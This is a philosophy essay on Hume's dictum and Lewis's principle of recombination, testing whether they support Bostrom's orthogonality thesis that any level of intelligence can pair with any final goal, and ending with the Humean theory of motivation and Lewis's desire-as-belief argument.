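States of mind are harder to classify by their intrinsic properties. David Armstrong defined them by their causal roles, meaning their typical causes and effects. On this account, pain is roughly the state that injury typically causes and that typically causes wincing, a desire for relief and the belief that one is in pain. Armstrong also used Hume's dictum to argue that someone could have an experience without believing they were having it. Barz sees a difficulty in combining these views. Suppose that the firing of certain nerve fibres fills the role of pain in human beings. If we describe the firing as pain, we have already mentioned the belief, just as we mention the sun when we call a burn "sunburn". If we describe the firing intrinsically, it could occur in a world where it never produces the belief, but there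 it would not fill the role and so would not be pain.

To solve this problem, Barz abandons Armstrong's definition and uses "pain" for a particular feeling, whatever that feeling causes. This is plausible for pain, but it helps little with states of mind that have no characteristic feeling.

### What "distinct" could mean

Daniel Stoljar separated several senses of "distinct" while working on a puzzle about physicalism. Many physicalists hold that psychological properties are distinct from physical properties and also that physical properties necessitate them, which seems to violate Hume's dictum. Stoljar replied that the puzzle disappears because, under each sense of "distinct", either these physicalists cannot hold that the properties are distinct or it is unclear whether the dictum is true.

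Two things are numerically distinct if they are not identical, and mereologically distinct if they share no part. They are modally distinct if they can exist apart, which could mean that at least one of them can exist without the other (weak) or that each can (strong). Philosophers also sometimes treat things as distinct when they are conceptually independent, so that one can understand what either of them is without thinking of the other. The senses give different answers about familiar pairs:

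| Pair | Not identical | No shared part | Conceptually independent | Each could exist without the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two billiard balls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two balls taken as one whole, and one of the balls | Yes | No | No | No |
| The set whose only member is Socrates, and Socrates | Yes | Yes, on the usual view | No | No |
| Scarlet and red | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| A statue and its clay | Disputed | No | Yes | Disputed |

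If "distinct" only meant "not identical", the dictum would be false of most of these pairs. The whole made up of two balls is not identical to either ball, but it could not exist without them. Bohn still defends this reading for concrete objects. He argues that we think two chairs are independent of each other because we find nothing incoherent in one existing or changing without the other. He sees no reason to treat a whole and its part differently if the whole is something other than its parts.

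Bohn recognises that his reading has a strange result. If your body has an arm of a certain mass, then having an arm of that mass is an intrinsic property of your body. If the body and the arm could vary independently, your body could keep this property even though neither of your arms had that mass. Bohn finds this incredible and concludes that either a whole is identical to its parts or there are no wholes, only things without parts.

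Most philosophers would rather limit the dictum to things that do not overlap, and with good reason. What a thing is like in itself includes what its parts are like, so a full description of a body already describes its arm. We need no mysterious connection to explain why the two match. Hume may have needed a similar limit. *A Third Type of Distinction in the Treatise* (Hakkarainen 2012) finds a potential contradiction between Hume's claims that complex perceptions consist of simple ones and that distinct things are separable. A complex perception could not survive the loss of its components, so it does not seem separable from them. Hakkarainen removes the contradiction by introducing a partial distinction between a complex perception and its components.

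Sets require a further limit on what counts as distinct. Socrates is a member of the set that contains only him, but members are not usually thought to be parts, so the two could count as distinct even though neither can exist without the other. Barz therefore proposes that distinct things share "no parts, constituents, or members".

Han (2012), in *Hume’s Principle for Humeans*, asks whether such a list of exceptions is principled. An opponent who thinks that causes necessitate their effects could ask why Humeans accept necessary connections between sets and members but not between causes and effects. Humeans could reply that parts and members are the only exceptions, but this gives the opponent no reason to agree. Han considers whether the exceptions are cases where perceiving one thing includes perceiving the other, as seeing Socrates and Plato together includes seeing Socrates. But seeing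 a white cup also includes seeing its whiteness, and the two are not necessarily connected, because the cup could have been black.

Han also considers Kit Fine's view that a set depends on its members because having them is part of its essence, or what it is to be that set. He doubts that Humeans can use this answer, partly because if an essence can involve other things, their opponent can say that producing a certain effect is part of a cause's essence.

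In *From constitutional necessities to causal necessities*, Jessica Wilson (2010) turns this worry into an argument against Humeans. They accept necessary connections between things that are "merely partly distinct", which she takes to include sets and their members, and natural kinds and some of their intrinsic properties. She argues that whatever facts justify believing in some of these connections also justify believing in some necessary causal connections. If she is right, someone who accepts that gold must have atomic number 79 cannot treat it as obvious that causal connections are never necessary.

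Talk of parts becomes unclear when we apply it to properties such as scarlet and red. Barz suggests that properties have constituents, as being unmarried is a constituent of being a bachelor. But a bachelor is a man who is also unmarried, whereas there is no separate ingredient we could add to red to get scarlet. Bohn avoids the problem by limiting his version of the dictum to objects. A scarlet ball is not a counterexample to that version, because the scarlet thing and the red thing are the same object.

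Jackson's more troublesome example is that anything coloured must be extended, or take up space, yet colour and extension do not seem to share a constituent. Barz grants that this may be so, but replies that a property can exist without anything having it, so the example does not show that either property depends on the other for its existence. This reply saves the dictum only by making it less useful. If the dictum concerns only whether objects or properties exist, it does not imply that an object with two properties could have had one and lacked the other. A version that did imply this would have to explain colour and extension.

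Properties can also exclude each other. For example, no ball can be red all over and green all over at once. Caulton (2024), in *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology*, answers that we should treat colour as one variable with many possible values. Redness and greenness do not vary independently, but each ball's colour can vary independently of its mass and of the other ball's colour. With two balls, three colours and four masses, there are 3² × 4² = 144 possibilities. This is a good answer when we already know which variables are independent, as we often do in physics.

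Conceptual independence is a poor guide to whether two things are distinct. We cannot understand what a sunburn is without thinking of the sun, but the same condition of the skin could exist without the sun. Conversely, people understood what water was long before anyone had heard of hydrogen, but if water is H₂O, there could not be water without hydrogen. In an example from Allan Gibbard, a statue and a lump of clay exist for exactly the same period. Some philosophers think that they are two things, because the clay could have survived being rolled into a ball and the statue could not. The idea of a statue does not involve clay, but this statue and this clay consist of the same particles in the same arrangement, so it would be a mistake to infer that one could have weighed more than the other.

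Many people seem to mean by "distinct" that each thing could exist without the other. *Perception and the Ontology of Causation* (2011) describes a principle, common in debates about perception, that a cause and its effect must be distinct existences in this sense. But on this definition, Hume's dictum becomes the claim that things that can exist apart can exist apart, which is true but useless as a premise. To show that two things were distinct, we would first have to show that each could exist without the other, and then we would not need the dictum. We would also not have shown that the two can exist together. For example, a ball can be red all over without being green all over, or green all over without being red all over, but it cannot be both at once.

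The weak modal sense makes the dictum false instead of trivial. Something can be red without being scarlet, so the two properties are distinct in the weak sense, but nothing can be scarlet without being red. Having no shared parts, constituents or members is therefore the best of these candidates, at least for objects, because only it excludes the accepted exceptions without assuming in advance that the remaining things can exist without each other.

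### Why believe the dictum?

Jessica Wilson observes that philosophers who rely on the dictum do not accept Hume's own arguments for it and have not offered others. Some have suggested that it is analytic (true because of what its words mean), and others that it is a substantive truth that we can know by intuition and have no good reason to question. Wilson sees some merit in both suggestions but argues that both fail.

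Schwarz shows in *Strong and Weak Humeanism* why the dictum can look analytic. According to what he calls weak Humeanism, a duplicate of a cup that stands on a table could exist without standing on a table. If this were false, every possible duplicate of the cup would stand on a table. Many philosophers define an intrinsic property as one on which duplicates cannot differ, so standing on a table would then be intrinsic to the cup. This contradicts the assumption that standing on a table is a matter of the cup's surroundings.

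Schwarz himself finds this suspicious, because it would mean that the dictum's opponents were rejecting a truth about the meanings of words. He suggests that they may not believe in intrinsic properties at all. They could more simply reject the definition. If things that differ only in their surroundings could turn out to have necessary connections, then "what all duplicates share" is not a good definition of "how a thing is in itself". The definition looks right only if we already believe something like the dictum.

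The appeal to intuition begins with cases like Bohn's two chairs, and deRosset sets out an argument meant to explain the intuition. If we examine a queen, we find that she came from a particular egg and sperm, just as we find that she is sitting on a particular throne. We find nothing about her that makes either connection necessary. If a feature can be necessary only because of some further feature of the thing that has it, she has no necessary connection to that egg and sperm, and the same reasoning applies to any wholly distinct things. An opponent can reply that some necessities have no further explanation, or that we have not looked hard enough.

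Bohn similarly argues that we should presume a thing possible until someone finds an incoherence in it. But gold with atomic number 78 would have passed that test before chemists studied gold. Bohn admits that every argument for the dictum begs the question. He thinks its best support may be that it gives us our best grasp of which possible worlds there are, but he concedes that this will not persuade a sceptic.

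Caulton defends the dictum by its usefulness in physics. It helps us find what he calls kinematical possibilities, the ways the things a theory describes could be arranged if its laws of motion were false. If the dictum is true of a theory's basic quantities, we can find these possibilities by letting the quantities vary freely. We can also reason in the other direction, from the possibilities to what exists. For example, if we take the distances between points as basic, we have to add a rule that the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Tim Maudlin objected to such rules as brute constraints, and argued that we can avoid them by treating paths through space as basic instead. Caulton regards this as a good use of the dictum, and adds that the dictum can be applied to theories in the mathematical form physicists give them.

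This method is attractive for choosing between theories, but it offers less support for showing that an unfamiliar combination is possible. In Maudlin's example, we discover that the distances constrain one another and conclude that they are not the independent basic quantities, rather than that the constraint is an illusion. If two features of a mind seemed to constrain each other, the same method could lead us to say that they were not distinct.

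The main rival to the dictum is the view that properties have their causal powers essentially. On this view, part of what it is to be negatively charged is to repel other negative charges. A particle that attracted them would have some other property, however similar it seemed to charge. In the view's favour, physicists identify charge by what it does, and a charge that did something entirely different in another world would be hard to recognise as charge. The view also explains why particles behave so regularly, without treating the regularity as a huge coincidence. If it is correct, the laws that govern charge are metaphysically necessary, and some causes necessitate their effects. Loewer largely sides with Lewis about laws, but in *Humean Supervenience* he has misgivings about an assumption Lewis shares with his critics, that basic properties are individuated in a way that makes the laws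 contingent. Humeans can reply that we can easily imagine charge obeying different laws, but their opponents will say that we are imagining a different property.

Even people who accept the dictum should check that a pair of things meets the following conditions before they apply it:

1. Both things are contingent.
2. We can say what each thing is like in itself, without mentioning the other thing, its causes or its effects.
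3. The things share no part, constituent or member, and neither is a more specific form of the other, as scarlet is of red.
4. They are two objects or events. If they are two properties of one object, we need a further reason to think that the dictum applies to them.
5. We have grounds for calling them distinct that do not already assume that they can exist apart.

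## The argument from recombination to free pairing, step by step

Suppose that one possible agent can plan well enough to run a government, and that another, perhaps a very simple one, wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Lewis's principle seems to let us take the planning from the first agent and the goal from the second and put them together. In full, the argument goes like this:

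1. Some possible agent has the capacity to plan at this level.
2. Some possible agent has counting sand as its only final goal.
3. The capacity in the first agent and the goal in the second are distinct existences.
4. For any two distinct existences, in the same world or in different ones, some world contains duplicates of both.
5. So some possible agent has both the capacity and the goal.

If the same reasoning works for every level of intelligence and every final goal, free pairing follows. Neither Lewis nor Bostrom gives this argument, which is a reconstruction from Lewis's principle and Bostrom's thesis. Bostrom does cite Lewis, but as a defender of Hume's theory of motivation.

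### Requiring a goal and ruling one out

To establish free pairing, the argument has to exclude two kinds of necessary connection, one in which a level of intelligence rules out some goal and one in which it requires some goal. The table covers three levels of intelligence and four final goals, and assumes for now that every agent has exactly one final goal. It shows which pairs are possible if the low and middle levels allow every goal, under three different suppositions about the top level.

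| Level | Count sand | Make paperclips | Find the truth | Help others | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Middle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Top, if it allows every goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Top, if it rules out counting sand | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Top, if it allows only finding the truth | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |

There are 12 pairs if pairing is free, 11 if the top level rules out counting sand, and 9 if the top level allows only the love of truth.

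Each half of Lewis's principle answers one of these two threats. According to the first half, anything can coexist with anything else, so some world contains both the top level of intelligence and the goal of counting sand, even if someone thinks that level rules the goal out. Someone may also think that the top level requires a love of truth, but according to the second half, anything can fail to coexist with anything else, so some world contains the capacity without the love of truth.

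The second reply is weaker than it looks, because Lewis's principle gives us a world without a duplicate of one particular love of truth, and that world might contain another love of truth with a different physical makeup. Similarly, a car without a duplicate of my engine may still have an engine. Even if the planner there has no love of truth at all, it might have no final goal of any kind. To get a brilliant agent that cares only about sand, we need a world that includes the capacity and the desire to count sand and leaves out every other goal.

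In *God's Problem of Cut-and-Paste*, Gordon states a version of the principle on which any arrangement of non-overlapping duplicates can make up everything in the space and time of some world. If a planner and a desire to count sand were two such objects, some world would contain them and nothing else.

The assumption that each agent has only one final goal also matters, since most people seem to have several. If an agent can have any selection of one or more of the four goals, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 selections at each level, and 45 combinations across the three levels. If the top level requires a love of truth but allows other goals too, only 8 of the 15 selections are possible there, and the total falls to 38. Each of the four goals still occurs in some agent at the top level, so anyone who checked only whether each goal could occur at each level would fill all 12 boxes and miss the requirement.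 Bostrom's examples avoid this problem because he imagines an AI whose *sole* fundamental goal is to count sand.

### The problem of position

Lewis claims only that things can coexist if they occupy different positions. Duplicates of a brilliant planner and a simple sand-counter can therefore exist side by side, but neither is a brilliant sand-counter, so step 5 does not follow. We need the capacity and the goal in the same agent, and it isn't obvious that they have positions within it. It would be odd, for example, to ask how far a woman's wish to help others is from her skill at planning.

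We can't solve the problem by deleting the condition about positions. As Gordon explains, such a condition keeps the principle from requiring a completely green thing in the same place as a completely red one. Without it, the principle would also imply that there could be an agent whose only final goal is to count sand and whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

Gordon mentions that other philosophers require only that the recombined things share no parts. This version would help if a goal and a capacity could be in the same place without sharing a part, as two radio signals perhaps can. But we would first have to show that they share no part, and having two words for them doesn't show that.

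### A planner and a store of goals

One way to solve the problem is to consider an agent that has separate components for its goal and its capacity. A store holds a description of the goal, and a planner reads the description and works out how to achieve it. Suppose we take the planner from a brilliant paperclip maker and the store from a dim sand-counter. By Lewis's principle, some world contains duplicates of these two components, connected in the way that the paperclip maker's own components were. Human minds may have no such components, but free pairing requires only one possible agent for each pair of goal and intelligence level.

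*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* traces the separation of intelligence from values to classical decision theory, where the variables for what an agent knows are independent of the variables for what it values. But variables can be independent in a theory without standing for separate components. For example, we can specify the temperature of a gas separately from its volume, but its temperature is not a part of the gas. So the theory gives us no reason to expect any particular agent to contain a store of goals, although it may help us design an agent that does.

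A more serious difficulty is that the planner has to be able to read the store. What a pattern represents depends partly on the planner that reads it, just as the letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German. A pattern that represents counting sand in one agent may represent something else in another, or nothing at all. Lewis's principle therefore gives us a brilliant planner connected to a duplicate of the sand-counter's store, but not necessarily a brilliant planner that wants to count sand.

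We could choose stores that all use the planner's own code, but that assumes that the code can express each goal and that the planner works equally well whichever goal it reads. These assumptions amount to most of what free pairing claims, at least for this kind of agent. Recombination does not support them, because they concern how the planner works.

A similar difficulty arises over whether the planner's ability is intrinsic to it. *Recombination And Intrinsicality* argues that the principle of recombination and a popular account of intrinsic properties can be justified only by each other. On that account, a thing's intrinsic properties are those it has independently of what accompanies it. To show by this test that the planner's ability is intrinsic, we would have to show that the planner could have it alongside any store of goals, which is very close to the conclusion we wanted to prove.

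Armstrong gives an argument that resembles this repair but avoids the problem of reading. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world, such as what would happen if we adopted some policy. He attaches it to a human-level AI with some goal G. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and chooses the one that best serves G. Armstrong concludes that the combined system is a superintelligent AI with goal G, so anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must also deny that an Oracle is possible.

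One might object that a human-level AI that consults an Oracle still has only human-level intelligence. Armstrong can reply that he measures intelligence by how effectively an agent achieves its goals, and that the AI and the Oracle together may achieve a great deal. This reply is reasonable if the AI asks the right questions, but it might not think of the best plans, and the Oracle would then never assess them. One might also object that if high intelligence does bring its own goals, the Oracle will have those goals too, and the combined system will have final goals besides G. Armstrong's argument is still better than the bare appeal to recombination, because he describes how the two parts work together.

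### Recombining properties

Perhaps a goal and a capacity are properties of an agent, like the colour and shape of a marble, rather than parts of it. Recombining individuals would then not be enough, as Russell and Hawthorne's example of red and square marbles shows, and we would need a principle that recombines properties.

In *The Principle of Recombination for Properties*, Schwarz proposes that for any pattern of fundamental properties and relations, some world realises it. A commenter asked why we couldn't get a red, twelve-sided thing by arranging many red objects in that shape. Schwarz answered that this would work if we added a rule allowing any arrangement in space and time, but that it would not help with properties such as mass and spin.

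If goals and levels of intelligence were like mass and spin, this principle would directly imply that brilliant sand-counters are possible. But Schwarz has to restrict the properties to which it applies, because nothing can be both red and not red, and an object that exists alone can't be an uncle. He requires the properties to be intrinsic and non-redundant, meaning that the distribution of some of them must never determine the distribution of all of them.

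Goals and capacities probably don't meet this requirement. On most views of the mind, fixing the properties and arrangement of every particle in the world also fixes what each agent can do and what it wants. To meet the requirement, goals and capacities would have to be basic features of the world alongside mass and charge. Some dualists may believe this, but it is an unlikely view for anyone who thinks an ordinary computer could be an intelligent agent.

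Restricting the principle to fundamental properties doesn't remove every difficulty. Schwarz points out that if 1,000 separate parts of an object weigh one gram each, the object itself can't weigh just one gram, and he is not sure how to change his principle to allow for this. Intelligence is like weight if an agent's ability to plan depends on what its parts are like and how they work together, because then we can't keep all of that the same and vary only the ability.

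Properties that depend on parts can also require or exclude one another. Lewis's *Critical Notice* discusses David Armstrong's treatment of hydrogen and helium. If being hydrogen and being helium were simple properties, the combinatorial view would imply that a single atom could be both. But Armstrong held that both are complex properties that share some ingredients, so they can be incompatible. Being a helium atom also requires having a neutron as a part. Lewis had doubts about the sense in which properties have ingredients, but he agreed that no atom is both.

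High intelligence and the love of truth might be related in a similar way. If both are complex and share a component, one could require the other without violating Hume's dictum, because they would not be wholly distinct. Anyone who defends premise 3 by treating goals and capacities as properties therefore has to say what those properties consist of.

David Armstrong offered another explanation for apparent conflicts between properties, that a law of nature sometimes prevents one thing from having both. For example, if positive and negative charge are simple properties, a particle could in principle have both, even if the laws prevent it. A defender of free pairing could give the same explanation if it turned out that no highly intelligent agent ever cared only about sand. But observation alone would not tell us whether a law prevented the combination or whether the two properties excluded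 each other by their nature.

### Recombining the smallest parts

We might avoid these questions by recombining things smaller than goals and capacities. Ismael, in *How to Be Humean*, quotes Lewis's claim that the world is "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". If a mind is just the arrangement of its tiny pieces, we don't need to say where in the agent its goal is. The principle implies that every arrangement of particles that fits into a possible spacetime is possible. If any of these arrangements would be a brilliant sand-counter, then a brilliant sand-counter is possible.

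But the principle doesn't imply that any of them would be, just as it doesn't determine which arrangements of atoms would be a flying pig. Suppose that a mind consists of four switches, each of which is on or off, and that all 2⁴ = 16 arrangements are possible. Say that a mind is bright if at least three switches are on and calm if at least three are off. Five arrangements are then bright, five are calm and six are neither. Although every arrangement is possible, no mind can be both bright and calm, because that would take at least six switches.

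Suppose instead that a mind is bright if its first switch is on and calm if its last switch is off. Eight of the 16 arrangements are then bright, eight are calm and four are both. The arrangements themselves haven't changed, so whether any of them is both bright and calm depends entirely on what it takes to be bright and what it takes to be calm.

There may be no smallest parts. In his *Critical Notice*, Lewis considers the possibility that the world is infinitely complex, with structures inside structures forever. In *Natural Properties and Atomicity in Modal Realism*, Borghini and Lando (2015) argue that something without parts could have had parts, and that recombination fails to account for this. Neither point seriously weakens this repair, because the pieces don't need to be indivisible. Transistors or nerve cells would do, since no single one of them has a final goal or can plan.

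The repair does limit what an opponent can say. Someone who accepts Lewis's principle but thinks that high intelligence excludes the goal of counting sand can't claim that some further rule forbids the arrangement of particles that would combine them. They have to argue that the exclusion follows from what it is to be intelligent or to have a goal. But the repair also makes most of the original argument unnecessary. It assumes that some arrangement of particles would have both the capacity and the goal, and given that premise, the argument no longer needs one possible agent with the capacity and another with the goal. A defender of free pairing would do better to describe such an arrangement, as people who design formal planners try to do.

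### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom's phrase "more or less any" allows for three exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations. An agent might not count as having a set of motivations unless they are integrated with its decision-making. And an intelligent mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom called these "weak constraints" in 2012. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) notes that he dropped the word "weak" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and argues that the exceptions "defeat the basic point" because they rule out indefinitely large ranges of goals at indefinitely large ranges of intelligence. Whether this is right depends on what each exception limits.

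The desire to be stupid limits how long an agent with that desire can stay intelligent. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent in the first place. But free pairing requires only that some agent be intelligent and have the desire at the same time, and a duplicate of an intelligent agent need not have become intelligent in any particular way. Lewis's principle even allows the combination to last. What happens in one minute of the agent's life is distinct from what happens in the next, so in some world one intelligent minute follows another for as long as we like, while the agent keeps trying and failing to make itself stupid.

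An agent might have no means of altering itself, so we don't need such a strange world. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal in every environment, from a weak one, on which each such pair is compatible in some environment. The desire to be stupid is a problem for the strong thesis but not for the weak one.

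Less peculiar goals may be unstable too. Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might change its own final goals. It might want to assure potential partners that it will keep its promises, or it might delete part of a complicated goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals and considers where such paths could end. If the orthogonality thesis is true, most goals are possible end points. If every superintelligence eventually accepts an objectively true morality, there is only one. There might also be a moderate number of end points, or none if goals never settle.

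Free pairing, as a claim about which combinations are possible at a given time, is compatible with all of these answers. All 12 pairs in the table could be possible even if the laws of our world ensured that every agent at the top level came to care only about the truth. In that case, only 9 pairs could last in our world. Lewis's principle would still imply that the other 3 last in other possible worlds, but this would be little help to someone trying to give an AI a goal that it will keep.

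The exception about memory arises from its limited size. A goal store of 10 bits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, so it can distinguish at most 1,024 goals. This limit mainly affects agents with little memory, but Bostrom's thesis matters most for highly intelligent agents, which could have much more.

A reader of Armstrong's paper pointed out that if a goal is an ordering of world states from better to worse, there are uncountably many goals, and any language with countably many expressions could describe only a vanishingly small minority of them. Counted this way, most goals are too complex for any agent with finite memory, however intelligent. The reader suggested that defenders of the orthogonality thesis are really defending an "Upscalability thesis", which holds that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible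 too. The argument from recombination could at best support a claim of this kind, because premise 2 starts with a goal that some possible agent has. This also weakens the objection that the exceptions defeat Bostrom's point, because a goal that no agent could have is not evidence that intelligence restricts what agents can want.

Of the three exceptions, this one most resembles Lewis's size-and-shape proviso, since both concern whether there is enough room. But Lewis's limit is far more generous. He needed it for collections as vast as the one in the Forrest–Armstrong argument, whereas Stuart Armstrong excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. Spacetime has plenty of room for five planets, and Lewis's principle would even let us connect a very dim planner to a library of that size. The planner would then have access to the description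 of an extremely complicated goal but could make little use of it.

The exception about integration is therefore the most important. Suppose that an agent's memory contains a file that says "count sand", but nothing in the agent reads the file. Counting sand is not one of the agent's goals, and extra memory would not make it one. Bostrom treats integration as a further demand on processing power and perhaps on intelligence, but it also affects whether the goal and the capacity are distinct. If having a goal consists partly in using it to make decisions, then the goal involves both the agent's memory and the part that makes decisions, which may be the same part that plans. Premise 3 would then be false, and Lewis's principle would not apply to the pair.

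Arbital applies the thesis only to goals that concern results. It excludes goals that specify how an agent must think, such as making paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't remove the overlap, because even an ordinary desire for paperclips has to guide an agent's decisions to be one of its goals.

Some overlap between intelligence and goals might be harmless to free pairing. Two semi-detached houses share a wall, and neither could be quite as it is without it, but the owners can still furnish their rooms however they like. Similarly, every final goal might require the same basic ability to choose actions that suit a goal, and this would not favour any goal over another. Free pairing would be threatened only if what an agent needs to plan well were also part of having some goals and not others.

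## Whether beliefs and desires can always come apart

Philosophers who apply Hume's dictum to the mind usually apply it to beliefs and desires. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe Hume as being as wary of necessary connections among psychological states as among external events. On their reading, he held that even in a perfectly rational agent, no belief requires a corresponding desire or vice versa. An opponent might say that anyone who believes it would be good to help a stranger must want to help, or that anyone who wants to help must believe it would be good.

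The word "must" is ambiguous here. It could mean that nobody can have the belief without the desire, or only that it would be irrational to do so. Two states are modally separable if each could occur without the other. A rule of rationality, however strict, leaves the belief and the desire modally separable because people can break it. Such a rule is therefore consistent with Hume's dictum, which excludes only connections that nobody could break.

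Suppose nobody could hold a certain belief without having a certain desire. Unless high intelligence also required that belief, this would not threaten the claim that any goal can be paired with any level of intelligence. But if every sufficiently intelligent agent had to believe that cruelty is bad, and nobody could believe this without wanting to prevent cruelty, then no such agent could care only about counting sand.

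### People who believe but are not moved

According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs move us to act only with the help of desires. Michael Smith gave the theory its best-known modern defence in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith holds that a reason that motivates someone always consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, according to Bromwich's *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (2009). For example, you go to the shop because you want milk and believe that the shop sells it.

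Smith distinguishes beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and the world is supposed to fit our desires. He explains this metaphor by what each state tends to do. If you see that the kettle is empty, a belief that it is full tends to disappear, while a desire for it to be full tends to persist and to dispose you to fill it. Smith argues that motivation always requires a desire, because to be motivated is to have a goal, and to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.

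Some philosophers reply that a single state can be both a belief and a desire. J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" for this supposed state in 1986, and people often attribute such a view to John McDowell and David McNaughton. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes besire theorists as holding that some beliefs, especially moral ones, have both directions of fit. On this view, your belief that you ought to visit a sick friend can move you to go without a separate desire to do what you ought.

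Hume's dictum cannot refute the besire theorist's view that a single state can be both a belief and a desire. The dictum rules out necessary connections only between distinct things, and a besire theorist does not think the belief and the desire are distinct. A Humean therefore needs some other reason to think there are two states.

One of Smith's two arguments is that a besire would be incoherent, because the same discovery would tend both to destroy it and to leave it in place. Bromwich answers that this would follow only if the belief and the desire had the same content. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found decisive evidence against it. But the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. The desire therefore has a different content from the belief, and the same discovery need not have both effects. Bromwich is right about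 this, and besires are at least coherent.

Smith's other argument is that people can keep a moral belief while losing the motivation to act on it. He takes this from Michael Stocker's discussion of various kinds of depression, and calls it a commonplace that such conditions can remove someone's motivation altogether without changing their view of what is good. Smith says besire theorists must hold that the belief and the desire cannot be separated, "not even modally". One person who still believes that she ought to visit her friend, but feels no inclination to go, would be a counterexample.

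Bromwich objects that Smith gives no argument for his claim that depressed people keep their moral beliefs when they lose their motivation. We observe only that they say they still have those beliefs. She cites clinical studies in which depressed people have irrational thoughts and see themselves, their surroundings and their future too negatively. If depression damages their moral beliefs as well as their motivation, they are not examples of people who have moral beliefs without the motivation.

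This is a fair complaint about Smith's evidence, but it gives little support to the view that besires exist. The studies show that depression distorts some beliefs. They do not show that it removes the relevant moral belief from everyone who stops being moved. A depressed man who thinks himself worthless may be quite certain that he ought to phone his daughter, feel guilty for that reason, and still not be moved to phone her. Besire theorists claim that such a man is impossible, so the possibility of such a case is enough to refute their claim.

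Those who hold that motivation is part of certain beliefs could instead say that such a belief motivates only when nothing interferes. Bromwich considers this weaker view but rejects it because it no longer makes motivation part of the belief. The weaker view also does not rule out pairing any goal with any level of intelligence, since an agent in which something always interfered could have the belief without the motivation.

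Besire theorists might also appeal to virtuous people, who reliably do what they believe to be right. Smith replies that virtuous people have good desires as well as true beliefs, so we can explain their reliability without besires. He adds that a virtuous person might become weak-willed and no longer be moved to act, even though she still sees clearly why she ought to. Bromwich objects to this example for the same reason she objects to the example of depression.

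Bromwich proposes that all beliefs can motivate, not only moral ones. She describes a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that the flatback turtle is endangered. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head, although she has no wish to deceive anyone. She later says she had no idea that any marine turtles were at risk, and she is not surprised when a reputable article contradicts her supposed belief. It is hard to see in what sense Margot has the belief. Bromwich concludes that beliefs are partly dispositions to act, think, feel and expect things. A Humean can accept this and still say that, if Margot had the belief, she would have nodded only because, like most people, she wants to answer truthfully. The example shows that a belief must make some difference to what a person does, but not that it could do so without any desire.

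Pettit, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), thought that Smith had neither found the central issue between Humeans and anti-Humeans nor given arguments that would settle it for the Humeans. Smith's examples of people who are not moved by their moral beliefs are still the most useful part of his case. They suggest that a moral belief can occur without the corresponding desire. The reverse is common enough, as when a smoker wants a cigarette that she thinks it would be bad to have. If we accept both kinds of example, we can show that the two states are modally separable without relying on the dictum, by describing someone who has one and lacks the other.

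Smith combines this separability condition on beliefs and desires with his less Humean view that reasoning from beliefs alone can produce a new desire. Hubbs (2015), in *On Humean Explanation and Practical Normativity*, argues that such combinations are unstable. He thinks anyone who accepts a Humean account of how desires explain actions is committed to a Humean account of what agents have reason to do. Anti-Humean accounts of reasons, he says, rest on a general picture of ideal rationality that does not fit Humean explanations. If Hubbs is right, Smith has to give up one of his two views. Someone who thinks beliefs and desires are separable could use the argument to reject universal standards for what to want, but someone sure that such standards exist could use it to reject the Humean account of action.

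In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) defends the theory only as a truth about the actions that human beings can perform, which is a much weaker claim than many Humeans make. He thinks the theory is not true of every possible agent. Nonhuman minds whose moral judgements are beliefs that motivate on their own may be metaphysically possible. This is compatible with free pairing, which requires only one possible agent for each combination of intelligence level and goal. Even if some brilliant minds have besires, others might not. But Sinhababu's evidence concerns how people feel and deliberate, so it does not show what happens in minds far more intelligent than ours.

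Sinhababu also discusses an objection that affects the whole debate. If "desire" means any state that can cause action together with a belief about means, then the Humean theory is true by definition, since a moral belief that moved people to act would count as a desire. Defined this weakly, the theory doesn't support modal separability, because the belief and the desire might be the same state. Sinhababu avoids the problem by giving desire several further features. For example, a desire makes it pleasant to imagine what one wants and draws attention to things connected with it, so a hungry person in a kitchen notices the pie and not the grain of the table.

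### Lewis's Desire as Belief thesis

Lewis approached the question through decision theory. In *Desire as belief*, published in 1988, he imagines a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. An opponent of Hume says that this belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that both warm desires, such as the wish to have Neiss as a colleague, and cold ones, such as the wish to hire the best candidate, can move you.

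Lewis used two functions to make the opponent's position precise. A credence function, C, gives the strength of a person's belief in each proposition as a number from 0 to 1. A value function, V, measures how much the person wants each proposition to be true. If a proposition could come true in several ways, its value is the average of the values of those ways, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. For example, a picnic might be worth 10 to you in dry weather and −5 in wet weather. If your credence that it will be dry is 0.8, the picnic is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. If that credence falls to 0.4, the picnic is worth 1.

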